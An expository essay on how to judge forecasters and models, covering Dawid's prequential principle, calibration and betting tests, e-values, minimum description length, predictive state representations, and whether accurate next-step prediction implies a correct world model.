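A theorem about infinitely many days is not enough to reject a forecaster after a thousand days. In 2004 Dawid proposed counting a theory as falsified if it gave a probability of one to an event specified in advance and the event did not occur. When Vovk objected that this was impractical, Dawid agreed that it was "completely unachievable". In practice testers rely on Cournot's principle, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot. If the forecasts give a very small probability to an event specified in advance, and it happens, that counts against them.

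The standardised sum of errors, which Dawid developed with Françoise Seillier-Moiseiwitsch, applies this idea to rain forecasts. The tester chooses a large number *B* and waits until the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the days so far exceeds it. She then divides the sum of the errors by √*B*. If the forecasts are right, the result is approximately normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, whatever forecasting system produced them.

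If *B* = 20 and a forecaster says 0.3 every day, each day adds 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the wait lasts 96 days, in which the forecasts imply 28.8 wet days. If 40 are wet, the result is 11.2/√20 = 2.5. If the forecasts are right, the chance of a result at least that far from zero in either direction is about 1.2%, so this is fairly strong evidence against them. A forecaster who says only 0.01 or 0.99 adds 0.0099 a day, and the tester would have to wait more than five years. Setting the length of the test this way ensures enough uncertainty for the normal approximation to work. Like calibration over all days, this test misses errors that cancel out, so testers also need to apply it to selected days.

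Forecasts of quantities allow an exact test. For each day, the tester finds the probability the forecast gave to values no higher than the one that occurred. If the forecasts are right and their distributions are continuous, these probabilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the example with a 4 every day, the probability is 0.977 on every day after the first, so the probabilities are clearly not spread evenly.

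### Betting against the forecaster

Checking calibration is also a special case of a more general test, in which a gambler bets against the forecaster at the odds the forecasts imply. If the forecast for rain is *p*, the gambler may buy any number of tickets at *p* pounds each, and each ticket pays £1 if it rains. Buying a negative number of tickets is a bet on a dry day. The gambler starts with £1 and may never risk going into debt. If the forecasts are right, each ticket's price equals its average payout, so the gambler has no reason to expect a profit. If the gambler becomes rich, that is evidence against the forecasts.

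Jean Ville published a result in 1939 that shows how strong this evidence is. If the forecasts are right, the chance that the gambler's capital ever reaches £*C* is at most 1/*C*. Otherwise, a gambler who stopped on reaching £*C* would end up with more than the starting £1 on average, which is impossible with fair bets.

Forecaster A ignored the barometer and always said 0.5, so a gambler who owns a barometer can profit by betting at A's odds. On days of falling pressure, he spends 80% of his money on tickets that cost 50p each and pay £1 if it rains. His money is multiplied by 1.8 if it rains and by 0.2 if it stays dry. On other days he bets on dry weather in the same way. If the barometer is right on nine of the first ten days, £1 becomes 1.8⁹ × 0.2, or about £40. If it is right on 27 of the first 30, £1 becomes about £62,000. If A's forecasts were right, the chance of ever winning that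 much would be at most 1 in 62,000.

If the falls in pressure follow no pattern, a gambler without a barometer can't beat A, because the past weather doesn't help him. Whether A fails therefore depends on what the gambler knows. Shafer (2023) openly accepts this in *Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting*, where the test is whether the forecasts are good relative to the tester's knowledge and skill.

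Betting also justifies the calibration test without assuming anything about where the outcomes come from. Suppose the gambler buys 0.05 tickets for every pound he has, every day. His capital is multiplied each day by 1 + 0.05(*y* − *p*). If after *n* days the frequency of rain exceeds the average forecast by 0.1 or more, his capital is at least e^(0.0025*n*) pounds, because ln(1 + *t*) is at least *t* − *t*² for small *t*. This lower bound passes £1 million after about 5,500 days. A gambler who doesn't know the size or direction of the error in advance can divide the initial £1 among many such strategies, some betting on rain and some against it. So either the forecasts are calibrated in the long run or his capital grows without limit. Dawid and Vovk prove similar results for many other tests. These tests satisfy both principles because the gambler uses only the issued forecasts and the outcomes.

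In a 2009 working paper also called *Prequential probability*, Vovk showed that for yes-or-no outcomes, betting tests are exactly as powerful as tests based on probabilities. For any event that a tester might count as evidence against a forecaster, the smallest starting capital from which a gambler can be sure of reaching £1 if the event happens equals the highest probability that any forecasting system gives the event. The proof covers every event likely to matter in practice. Rejecting a list of forecasts therefore means rejecting every forecasting system that could have issued them. In Dawid and Vovk's example, a tester must reject both the autoregressive and independent systems or neither.

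### Why forecasters who pass enough tests come to agree

A tester who may choose any days can make any forecaster fail by picking only days when it rained. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, avoided this by allowing only selection rules that a computer could apply. There are countably many such rules, so a forecaster with the right joint distribution passes all the resulting tests with probability one. Dawid says he wasn't particularly interested in computers and only needed a list of tests that was broad but not too long.

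Two computable forecasters who pass all these tests must come to agree. A computer can pick out the days on which the first forecaster's probability of rain is higher than the second's by at least 0.1 before the outcomes are known. If there were infinitely many such days, both forecasters would have to be calibrated on them. Each forecaster's average probability on those days would then have to approach the frequency of rain, which is impossible when one forecaster's probability is always higher by at least 0.1. There can therefore be only finitely many such days, and the same argument works for any gap, however small.

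Dawid started from a philosophy in which probability doesn't exist, yet concluded that the agreed values can count as the correct, objective probabilities for that sequence of outcomes. This gives a meaning to the probability of rain on a particular day, which happens only once, without appealing to repeated trials. But the agreed values depend on the information that the tests may use. If the tests can't use barometer readings, forecaster A can pass them all.

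The theorem also gives no bound on how long the forecasters will take to agree, and any finite record is compatible with a disagreement that lasts for the next thousand years. It offers reassurance about the accuracy of a system's model only for the history that occurred.

### Summed log scores, likelihoods and winnings

The gambler's winnings and the log score measure the same thing. Multiplying the probabilities a system gave to successive outcomes gives its probability for the whole sequence, so its log scores add up to minus the logarithm of that probability. In the two-day example, if both days are wet, system A's total is −ln 0.3 − ln 0.6 = −ln 0.18 ≈ 1.715.

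System B gives the same sequence a probability of 0.27, and its total log score is 1.309. The gap between the two totals is 0.405, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, 0.27/0.18 = 1.5. Suppose a gambler who believes B starts with £1 and bets against A, dividing all his capital between rain and no rain in proportion to B's probabilities. Each day his capital is multiplied by B's probability for what happened divided by A's. After the first day he still has £1, because the systems agree, and after the second he has £1 × 0.9/0.6 = £1.50. His capital in pounds equals the likelihood ratio, so its logarithm is the gap between the log scores.

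In the town with the barometer, the average log scores of forecasters A and B differ by 0.368. The logarithm of the gambler's capital grows by that amount each day on average, so £1 becomes about £62,000 in thirty days. A small difference between two average log scores can therefore be overwhelming evidence if the record is long enough.

The equivalence also means that a tester can compare two systems by their likelihoods and lose nothing by obeying the weak principle, since the likelihood depends only on the issued forecasts. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) notes, however, that good calibration doesn't imply that a coherent joint distribution lies behind the forecasts, though Dawid would not regard this as a defect.

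Other proper scores lack these connections. Suppose a system gave rain a probability of 0.18 on the first day and 1 on the second. It would give two wet days the same probability as system A did, and so get the same total log score, but its total Brier score would be 0.67 and A's would be 0.65. So a total Brier score depends on how a system's probability for the whole sequence is split across the days, and it isn't the logarithm of winnings in this betting game.

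A sum of other proper scores remains proper, and Pacchiardi and colleagues prove this even for forecasts that depend on the entire history. But the guarantee holds on average over all possible sequences, and a tester sees only one of them.

### E-values and the freedom to stop

Shafer turns the gambler's winnings into a general method of statistical testing. His central principle is that successive bets discredit a forecaster to the extent that they multiply the gambler's initial capital. He calls the ratio of final to initial capital the betting score, and many statisticians call it an e-value.

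The main attraction of this view is that testers may decide as they go along whether to collect more data. In the 1930s Joseph Rhine's laboratory at Duke University ran experiments on extrasensory perception, and stopped testing each subject once the success rate looked statistically significant. This is a serious mistake with an ordinary significance test, because a tester who keeps collecting data until the result is significant at the 5% level will eventually succeed even if there is no effect. But by Ville's inequality, a gambler betting against correct forecasts has at most a 5% chance of ever turning £1 into £20, however he decides when to stop.

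Shafer's rules prevent some other ways of cheating. A gambler who runs several bets against the same forecaster must add up the results, losses included, and may not borrow to recover from a bad run. He also has to report what he has at the end, even if he was richer earlier. Dawid and Vovk instead suggested using the highest capital reached. That is legitimate if one treats the result as a significance level, with a peak of £20 corresponding to 0.05. But as Shafer points out, a significance level of 0.05 is weaker evidence than a final capital of £20.

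A tester often wants to reject a whole family of models instead of a single list of forecasts. Dixit and Martin (2024) build a test for this in *Anytime valid and asymptotically efficient inference driven by predictive recursion*. A gambler forecasts each observation from a flexible mixture of distributions and revises the mixture after every outcome. The test divides the probability that his forecasts gave to the data by the highest probability that any model in the family, picked in hindsight, gives to the same data. If the ratio is large, the gambler has forecast the data better than every model in the family. The method belongs to the literature on e-values, which Ramdas and colleagues surveyed in 2023.

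Shafer also proposes making the models in a family bet against each other and reporting those that did best. This shows which models predicted the data well without implying that any of them produced it. Since the method needs only forecasts, the family can include neural networks and physical weather models.

### Choosing between models

Summed scores also help with overfitting. A curve with enough adjustable constants can pass through every point in a data set and still be useless for predicting the next one. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, describes a remedy that the information theorist Jorma Rissanen and Dawid proposed independently in 1984. Each model forecasts every observation using constants estimated only from the earlier ones, and the model with the lowest total log score is chosen. Fitting noise doesn't improve a model's score,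 because no observation is used in its own forecast.

Rissanen was thinking about data compression. If the logarithms are to base 2, the total log score is the number of bits needed to record the data using a code based on the model's forecasts. The best model on this criterion therefore gives the shortest description of the data, hence the name "minimum description length".

Suppose that 60 days out of 100 are wet, and compare two models by their total log score, where lower is better. The first gives rain a probability of 0.5 every day and scores 100 ln 2 = 69.3. The second assumes that the chance of rain is constant but unknown. The best constant, 0.6, would have scored 67.3, but nobody knew it at the start. If the second model instead learns as it goes, giving rain a probability of (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *r* wet days out of *n*, it scores 69.4, slightly worse than the first. With 65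 wet days, it would score 66.9 and beat the first.

The difference between 69.4 and 67.3 is the added penalty for having to learn the constant. For a model with *k* constants, this added penalty is typically about (*k*/2) ln *n* after *n* observations, so complicated models have to predict much better to make up for it. The penalty also depends on the learning rule. A model that used the plain frequency *r*/*n* would give rain no chance after two dry days, and would get an infinite penalty if the third was wet. Grünwald also cautions that, for models that plug in their latest estimates, the general proofs of the formula assume that some version of the model is true.

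This method favours the model that predicts better, which is not always the true one. If the chance of rain is really 0.52, the model with the unknown constant is right and the model with 0.5 is wrong. But knowing the true chance helps so little that the wrong model has the lower total, on average, for about the first 4,000 days.

Cross-validation, a more common remedy for overfitting, predicts each observation from all the others, including later ones. *Prequential Analysis*, a 2008 conference tutorial, points out that two observations can then each contribute to the forecast of the other, which leaves the assessment somewhat too optimistic. This can't happen when each observation is forecast only from earlier ones.

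### Learning from scores when no model is true

*Prequential posteriors* (Sinha Roy, Everitt and colleagues, 2025) uses summed scores to train forecasting systems. Ordinary Bayesian learning multiplies the initial weight of each possible setting of a model's constants by the probability that the setting gave to the data. This method instead multiplies the weight by e raised to minus the setting's total score. With the log score, the two methods are identical. Other scores are useful because many modern neural networks can generate examples of possible weather but can't calculate the probability of any particular weather, which the log score requires.

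Sinha Roy and colleagues prove, without assuming that any setting is true, that under certain conditions the weight gathers around the settings with the best one-step forecasts. An example they take from Dawid and Skouras shows why the forecasts must be judged on the history that occurred. Someone draws one number at random from a distribution with mean 0, and every later observation is that number plus fresh noise. The forecaster has to predict all the observations with a single constant. The constant that does best on average over all possible sequences is 0. But if the number drawn was 1.5, the best constant for this sequence is 1.5, and a forecaster who minimises her total squared error will find it.

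They tested the method on Lorenz 96, a set of equations that imitates some features of the atmosphere. It has 8 slow variables, which the forecaster observes, and 256 hidden fast ones. They trained a small neural network to forecast the slow variables without giving it any equations, and compared it with a standard method called the ensemble Kalman filter, which used a simplified version of the equations with random noise in place of the fast variables. The filter forecast better at first but didn't improve, and the network eventually overtook it. The result would probably have been different if the filter had used the full equations, but forecasters rarely have the full equations for anything as complicated as the atmosphere.

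### The limit of one step ahead

Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that he was still as confused about the prequential principle as when he introduced it, and that it was "rather vague". He didn't think it had much effect on the work of statisticians other than his two interviewers and perhaps a few others. The growth of betting-based tests suggests he may be underestimating its influence, but most people who use those tests don't need to accept his philosophy.

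He also admits a more definite limitation. The theory works when the forecaster predicts one step ahead, learns the outcome and then predicts again. If she forecasts a week ahead every day, the results depend on assumptions about the underlying model. "Predicting a week ahead is a pretty important problem," he says, "but I don't know what to do with it."

However, the errors are now correlated. Suppose a forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain for each of the next seven days, and it rains on all seven. If her system treats the days as independent, it assigned this outcome a probability of 1 in 128. If it assumes the same weather all week, the probability was 1 in 2. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so a tester who sees only the forecasts can't tell whether the wet week is strong evidence against her or no evidence at all.

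There are partial remedies. The tester could ask for a probability for each of the 128 possible patterns of wet and dry days in a week, which makes the whole week a single step, but few forecasters could supply these probabilities. Or she could examine only the forecasts for Mondays. The usual theory applies if the forecaster issues each one after learning the previous Monday's outcome, but this test ignores six sevenths of the record. A gambler could keep a separate account for each day of the week and add them up on a date fixed in advance, which uses all the forecasts but usually gives weaker evidence than a single account.

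Shafer's rules also let a gambler bet on how the forecaster will revise her probabilities. If she updates her forecast for next Sunday every evening, she is in effect quoting a new price for the same ticket each time, and the gambler may buy at today's price and sell at tomorrow's. This turns a week-ahead forecast into a series of one-step forecasts of her own next opinion, and the weather enters only at the last step. If her opinions drift in a predictable direction, she will lose money before Sunday arrives.

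## The second view: knowledge of the world consists of predictions

Dawid's weak prequential principle is a rule for testing forecasters. The second view is the stronger claim that a model has no content beyond its predictions. Two models that would make the same predictions in every possible situation are then the same model. These situations include histories that never happened and actions nobody took, which a tester following Dawid's principle would ignore.

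C. S. Peirce gave an early version of this view in his 1878 essay *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*. His pragmatic maxim equates our idea of a thing with our idea of its practical effects. For example, to call a stone hard is to say that many other substances will not scratch it. Peirce at first thought it was only a matter of wording whether a diamond that burned up before anyone touched it had been hard. He later decided that whether it would have resisted scratching is a matter of fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Making Beliefs Pay Rent* turns the maxim into advice to ask what experience a belief leads you to expect, and to drop the belief if it leads you to expect none. Two people may argue about whether a tree makes a sound when it falls in an empty forest, but if they expect the same thing from a tape recorder left there, they disagree only about the meaning of "sound".

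### Knowledge a machine can check

The technical version comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from the consequences of their actions. *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), by Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, argued that a machine can build up and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. Otherwise people have to find the mistakes, and the machine's knowledge can't grow beyond what they can keep track of. Sutton's example is early chess programs, which followed programmers' rules about what to play in each kind of position. As the rules multiplied, they interacted in unexpected ways, and programs that searched through the consequences of each move overtook the rule-based ones. A database that contains the sentence "Birds have wings" has the same weakness, because it can't check whether birds have wings.

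In a companion essay, Sutton (2001) adds that a connection to the senses is not enough. Suppose a robot's camera program labels an object a chair. If the label is wrong, a person has to notice. But if the robot can try to sit down and measure whether it succeeded, it can correct its own labels. "That is a chair" then amounts to a prediction about what will happen if the robot tries to sit.

This is a good reason for designers to prefer knowledge in the form of predictions. It doesn't show that all knowledge has that form, because a true sentence in a database can be useful even if the machine can't check it.

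### General value functions

Researchers in this programme usually write predictions as general value functions. Each one specifies a way of acting, a condition for stopping, and something to measure along the way. Its correct value, as Ring (2021), in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, defines it, is

*f*(*s*) = E[*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ₋₁ + *z*ₖ].

Here E stands for the average over everything that might happen if the agent starts in state *s* and acts in the specified way until it stops at step *k*. The agent collects a number *c* at each step and a final number *z* when it stops. If a robot drives towards the nearest wall, with *c* = 1 for each step forward and *z* = 0, the value is the expected number of steps to the wall. If it throws a ball at a basket, with *c* = 0 throughout and *z* = 1 for a hit, the value is the probability of scoring. A yes-or-no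 forecast about the result of an action is therefore a special case. In general, the function gives only an average, not a full probability distribution. Some versions have no stopping point and instead give less weight to values further in the future.

Forecasts in this view normally reach more than one step ahead, a case Dawid didn't know how to handle. A robot learns them by temporal-difference learning, which compares each estimate with the next one. Suppose it estimates ten steps to the wall, takes one step, and now estimates eleven more. The first estimate should have been closer to twelve, and the robot can correct it without reaching the wall. The gambler who bets on how a forecaster will revise her forecast for Sunday exploits the same relation between successive forecasts. A robot heading for the kitchen can also improve its forecasts about walls from any step that happens to take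 it towards one. Ring reports that a system called Horde learned thousands of general value functions at once in this way.

### From one touch sensor to a floor plan

Ring claims that all knowledge is private and reduces to predictions about one's own senses and actions. "My keys are in my pocket" means that if I put my hand in my pocket, I will feel keys. Abstract ideas are harder to reduce this way, so Ring works through the example of an imaginary robot that starts with almost nothing. It has a camera whose pixels arrive in scrambled order and a finger with a sensor that reads 1 on contact and 0 otherwise. It can roll forwards or backwards, turn 30 degrees left or right, and extend the finger.

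The lowest forecast is whether the sensor would read 1 if the robot extended its finger now. The next is what that forecast would become if the robot first turned left. Repeating this step gives twelve forecasts, arranged like the numbers on a clock, of what the robot could touch around it. From these the robot can forecast whether it could turn to face something touchable, and then how many times it would have to roll forward before it could. This number behaves like a distance. A wall is something the robot can roll alongside for a long time while remaining able to turn, approach and touch it. A room has walls a short distance away on four sides, and a doorway has something touchable close by on the left and right and a room ahead. By the twelfth layer the robot can tell rooms apart by how they connect, which gives it something like a floor plan. Every forecast is still about what a single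 touch sensor would read after some course of action.

The construction makes it plausible that predictions can express facts about walls and rooms, as Ring intended. It is weaker evidence that a machine could acquire such knowledge, because Ring chose every prediction by hand and assumed a perfect learning method with unlimited experience. Ring's account leaves open how an agent should decide what to predict. In 2026 The Decoder reported Sutton's view that the big missing prerequisite is reliable continual learning, since neural networks often overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new.

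Ring also leaves open whether the method extends to mathematics or ancient history. A statement about ancient Rome might translate into predictions about what people would find in archives and excavations. But if two conflicting accounts of a Roman's last meal yield exactly the same predictions, they count as one account under the predictive view, while most people would say that at most one of them is true.

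### When two histories are the same state

The mathematical support for this view comes from a definition of "state" based only on predictions. Two histories leave a system in the same state if each possible future has the same probability after either history. If someone can act on the system, the probabilities must match for every course of action.

One example is a machine with two hidden positions, left and right, and two buttons, float and reset. Float moves the machine to the left or right with probability 0.5 each, and the display always reads 0. Reset moves it to the right, and the display reads 1 if it was already there and 0 if it was on the left. The table gives the probability of several results, first for someone who knows the position and then for someone who knows only the history.

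| Test | Machine on the left | Machine on the right | After a reset | After a float |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset shows 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reset shows 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Float, then reset shows 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Float shows 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The probability of any later sequence of presses and readings, however long, depends only on whether the last button pressed was reset or float. There are therefore two predictive states, and someone who remembers only the last button pressed can forecast as well as someone who remembers everything.

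One of these two states means "certainly on the right" and the other means "equally likely to be on either side". No history shows that the machine is on the left, so the two states aren't the machine's two positions. A different machine with no positions could toss a coin whenever somebody presses reset after a float, and its readings would have the same probabilities under every sequence of presses. According to the second view, someone who believes the machine has positions and someone who believes it tosses a coin know the same thing about it.

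The machine is a simplified version of an example in *Predictive Representations of State*, by Littman, Sutton and Singh. The paper defines a test as a sequence of actions and observations. A test's probability is the probability of getting those observations if someone takes those actions. A predictive state representation is a list of such probabilities from which one can calculate the probability of every other test. The paper proves that a list of at most *n* tests is enough for an environment with *n* hidden positions.

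The proof starts with a row of *n* numbers for each test, giving its probability from each hidden position, as in the first two columns of the table. At most *n* such rows can be independent, so every other row is a weighted sum of those. The same weights still work for someone who doesn't know the position and averages over the possibilities. In the table, subtracting the row for "reset shows 1" from the row for "float shows 0" gives "reset shows 0", and halving the row for "float shows 0" gives "float, then reset shows 1". Both calculations hold in the last two columns as well as the first two, so two tests are enough for two positions.

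Their original machine has five positions in a line. A float moves it one place left or right at random, except that it may stay put at an end. The chance that a reset shows 1 is 1 straight after another reset, 0.5 after one or two floats, and 0.375 after three or four, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. A forecaster who remembered only a fixed number of recent presses, such as the last ten, would sometimes be wrong. The machine has infinitely many predictive states, because each further float changes the probability of some test. Yet the probabilities of five tests are enough to calculate all the others. Littman and colleagues didn't say how a system could learn such a list from experience. *Learning Predictive State Representations*, by Singh, Littman and colleagues, later gave the first algorithm for it.

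Physicists reached a similar definition for processes that people observe but do not act on. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) put two histories in the same group if each possible future has the same probability after one as after the other, and they call each group a causal state. They use "causal" only in the weak sense that one kind of event regularly follows another. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) applies the same definition to models of magnetic spins arranged in a line.

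Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no other way of grouping histories predicts better, and that any grouping that predicts equally well needs at least as much memory. In the small machine, suppose somebody chooses the buttons by tossing a coin, so half of all resets follow a reset and half follow a float. A forecaster who keeps the two states apart gives "reset shows 1" a probability of 1 or 0.5, and her log score on resets averages 0.347. If she merges the states, her best forecast is always 0.75, and her average log score rises to 0.562, which is worse. Merging states that differ always makes predictions less accurate, while splitting a state into smaller groups takes more memory without improving them. The best grouping is therefore unique, apart from histories with zero probability.

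This is the strongest argument for the second view, because a perfect predictor that wastes no memory can have only one set of states. The theorem doesn't show that a trained network will learn those states, or that they are the parts somebody used to build the machine.

### Why the definition needs every prediction

The definition requires agreement on every possible test, and a tester who tries only some of them can miss most of what there is to know. Someone who presses only float sees 0 every time. A program that always forecasts 0 would get a perfect score from this tester under any of the usual scoring rules, even though it has no information about what a reset would do. Pressing only reset is no better, because the display always shows 1 from the second press onwards.

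*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) extends causal states to devices with inputs. Two histories belong to the same causal state only if they give the same predictions about the outputs for every future input. One example device has two states. It stays in one state and appears to have 0 bits of memory when every input is 1, but spends half its time in each state and has 1 bit of memory when the inputs come from a fair coin. How much there is to know about the device, as measured by its behaviour, therefore depends on the inputs it receives.

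Short tests can also mislead. In the five-position machine, a reset shows 1 with probability 0.5 after either one float or two, so a tester who asks only about the next press would treat the two histories as the same state. But if the tester floats once more and then resets, the probability of a 1 is 0.5 for the first history and 0.375 for the second. Shalizi and Crutchfield note this limitation in their theorem: if the task is to predict only a fixed number of steps ahead, a cruder grouping of histories can predict just as well with less memory.

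With two buttons and two possible readings, there are more than a million tests of ten presses. If a tester knew that the machine had at most five positions, five tests of at most five presses each would determine the rest. But a record of readings can't establish that limit, because the machine might have a sixth position that it reaches only after a rare sequence of presses. The tester also can't press both buttons at once, so to compare what they do, she has to return the machine to the same state, which is easy with a reset button and often impossible without one. The second view's standard for knowledge is therefore clear, but a finite test can't show that a system meets it unless the tester already knows something about the environment.

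### A predictor that repeats the last signal

Researchers who work with general value functions have found a more practical problem, which is that the predictor with the lower error can be the less useful one. *What's a good prediction?* (Kearney, Koop and Pilarski, 2020) starts with a constructed signal that jumps from 0 to 1, stays there for a while and drops back. The task is to forecast the sum of its future values, with each step counting 0.3 times as much as the one before. One predictor rises shortly before the signal does and falls shortly before it drops. The other, called a tracker, repeats the signal's previous value, so it always changes too late. The tracker has the lower total error, but it would be useless to a robot trying to avoid collisions, because its forecast would arrive after the collision.

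They then built part of Ring's construction in the video game Minecraft. The agent was in a square pen, 30 blocks on a side, and received an image and a signal that showed whether it was touching something. It had to forecast whether it would touch something if it reached out, and then whether it would touch something if it turned left or right before reaching out. One version of the touch forecast used 100 randomly chosen pixels from the image. The other had a single input that never changed, so it could store only one number, which followed the most recent touch signals.

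Over 250,000 steps, averaged across 30 trials, the tracker again accumulated less measured error. Kearney and colleagues then used each touch forecast as the target for learning the forecasts about left and right. The measured errors in this second layer were almost the same for both versions, though slightly higher for the tracker. Because the layout of the pen was known, they could also compare the forecasts with the actual walls as the agent approached a wall and turned left. The forecasts built on the tracker were badly wrong, indicating a wall on the right before the agent had turned and a wall on the left as it was turning away from one.

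Their remedy is to examine how the predictor learns. They used a method that gives each input its own step size, which controls how much the input's weight changes after each error. The step size shrinks as the weight settles. They divided the size of each weight by its step size, so an input scores highly if it matters to the forecast and its weight has stopped changing. This measure distinguished the tracker from the anticipating predictor in both layers, while step sizes alone distinguished them only in the second. The evidence is limited because it comes from one simple pen and two predictors whose merits the researchers already knew. The remedy also loses part of the second view's appeal, because it relies on something other than predictions to judge knowledge.

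A defender of the view can answer that the problem is how the researchers measured error. The measure in the Minecraft experiment estimates how much a predictor could still improve with the inputs it has, and Kearney and colleagues say that a good score on it does not imply accuracy. A predictor with one constant input has little room to improve, so it scores well however bad its forecasts are. When the researchers compared the forecasts with the walls, the anticipating predictor was more accurate.

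The choice of penalty matters too. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (Kearney and Pilarski, 2019) had earlier reported that a tracker beat an anticipating predictor on recordings of a robotic arm's elbow angle, using absolute error. That penalty rewards exaggeration. If the chance of contact is 30%, a tracker that outputs 0 will on average beat a forecast of 0.3 on absolute error but lose to it on the Brier score. This may not explain the arm result, since an anticipating predictor with large enough errors will lose to a tracker under any reasonable penalty.

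The defender's best reply is that the original test included too few predictions to reveal how badly the tracker predicts. A touch signal stays the same at most steps, so repeating it is usually right, and an average over all steps hides errors at the few moments when it changes. If the tester stops the agent in front of a wall, asks for a forecast and then has it reach out, the tracker fails at once. The mistaken forecasts about left and right are also failed predictions. On this reading, the experiment shows that the tracker lacks knowledge because it predicts badly.

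But then somebody has to decide which situations to test and how much each should count. Kearney and Pilarski argue that nothing in the world makes one set of situations the right one. They borrow a case from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a traveller sees a real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts. The traveller's judgement is reliable if we count only this barn, but not if we count the whole district. Similarly, a tester who wants a robot to avoid collisions should give most weight to the moments before contact, while one who only wants to know how much of the day the robot spends against a wall could use the tracker.

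## The third view: a good forecaster can have a wrong model

On the third view, an accurate model is one that is true of the environment. A forecaster can predict well with a false model or badly with a true one, so successes like the tracker's in Minecraft are to be expected. A defender of the second view can blame that success on a test with too few predictions, but on the third view better tests only partly solve the problem. This view is old. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, recalls that Descartes wrote a scathing review of Galileo's *Two New Sciences*, mostly because Galileo had not identified the causes of what he described.

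### Near-perfect prediction without knowledge

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game called cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping disks into an upright grid with seven columns. They may choose any column that isn't full, and they keep playing until the grid is full, even if somebody gets four in a row. To know which moves are legal, a forecaster only needs to know how many disks are in each column.

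A guesser could ignore the board and give each column a probability of 1/7. If the grid has 1,000 rows, each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 disks, so there are 1,001⁷ possible boards. In 1,000⁷ of them, or (1,000/1,001)⁷ = 99.3% of the total, no column is full and every guess is legal. On a grid with six rows, the same calculation gives 34%. Making the grid taller therefore raises the guesser's grade from poor to nearly perfect, although the guesser still knows nothing about the board.

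Yet the same paper proves, as its Proposition 2.3, that a forecaster whose next-step predictions are exactly right has recovered the rules. "Exactly right" means that after every legal history, the forecaster gives a positive probability to every legal move and zero to every illegal one. The proof is short. A sequence of moves is legal if and only if each move is legal when a player makes it. A model can generate a sequence if and only if it gives each move a positive probability at that point. So a model that is right about every single move is right about every sequence. (The theorem concerns only which moves are possible, not how likely they are.)

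The two results are compatible because the guesser makes all its mistakes on the 0.7% of boards with a full column. Those are the only boards where the position of the disks affects which moves are legal, so average accuracy over all boards barely depends on whether a system tracks which columns are full.

Longer test sequences can reveal differences between states that shorter ones miss. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about machines with finitely many states, if a machine has no redundant states, then for any two of its states some sequence is legal from one and illegal from the other. But that sequence may be long. For example, any 999 moves are legal from both an empty grid and a grid with a single disk in the first column. The shortest sequence that separates them is 1,000 consecutive disks dropped into the first column.

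Vafa and colleagues therefore look for sequences of moves that are legal from one board but not from another, where only the last move makes the difference. They check whether a model allows each sequence from the first board and rejects it from the second. The guesser scores zero because it allows every sequence from every board. They also check whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same board. The guesser passes this check perfectly, for the same reason, so a tester needs both checks. The researchers applied them to networks trained on taxi routes and Othello games.

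Longer tests are a good reply if "accurate" means right about histories that did not occur. But to find the sequences that matter, the tester must already know the rules.

More data can sometimes achieve the same result without that knowledge. *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (2026) considers machines with randomly drawn rules. A learner sees random sequences of inputs, each with a single yes-or-no label that depends on the machine's final state. For typical machines, the learner can construct a machine that is right about every sufficiently long sequence, including sequences so rare that nobody would ever see one. The number of examples needed grows only as a power of the number of states and doesn't depend on how small an error the learner will tolerate. However, the method reconstructs the states to which a machine keeps returning. In cumulative Connect-4,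 nobody removes a disk, so no board recurs. A learner who has watched only the first 1,000 moves of many games has never seen a full column rule out a move.

The grading also makes the guesser look better than it is. Near the end of a game, only one column has room. Someone who knows the rules gives the next move a probability of 1, while the guesser gives it 1/7, so a gambler who knows the rules can multiply his money by seven on each such move by betting at the guesser's odds. Ten such moves turn £1 into about £282 million. A proper score added up over one complete game would show how poorly the guesser predicts.

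But if the record stops after 1,000 moves and the players chose their columns at random, no bet against the guesser has an advantage, because its probabilities were right for the moves that were played. A follower of Dawid would have no complaint, and anyone who only needs to forecast the opening can reasonably say the missing knowledge doesn't matter.

### When a false model forecasts better

Suppose that tomorrow's temperature depends on today's temperature and on air pressure. For simplicity, pressure has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with today's temperature. The unpredictable part of tomorrow's temperature also has a variance of 1. Each unit of pressure adds 0.2 to tomorrow's temperature. Two forecasters have records of 20 past days. The first estimates the effect of pressure from those records. The second assumes pressure has no effect, so her model is false.

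Shmueli uses a standard formula for the squared error that a forecaster can expect on a new case:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + estimation variance.

Noise adds 1 to each forecaster's expected squared error. The second forecaster is wrong by 0.2 times the pressure, which adds an average of 0.04 when squared. The first has no bias, but estimating the effect of pressure from 20 days of data gives a variance of about 1/20, which adds 0.05. Both also have the same small error from estimating the effect of today's temperature. Leaving that out, the false model has an expected squared error of 1.04 and the true one 1.05. The first forecaster's estimate of the pressure effect is typically off by 0.22, which is more than the effect, and nearly one time in five it will have the wrong sign.

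In general, leaving out predictors improves forecasts if the noise variance times the number of predictors left out is greater than the variation in the data that only those predictors explain. Here 1 is greater than 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, so the false model forecasts better. False models therefore have the advantage when data are noisy or scarce and the effects they ignore are small. Correlation between the predictors also helps them. If pressure had a correlation of 0.8 with today's temperature, only 36% of its variance would be new information, and the false model would forecast better until there were about 69 days of records. Shmueli quotes Hagerty and Srinivasan's 1991 warning that it is not valid to conclude that the model with better predictions is "truer".

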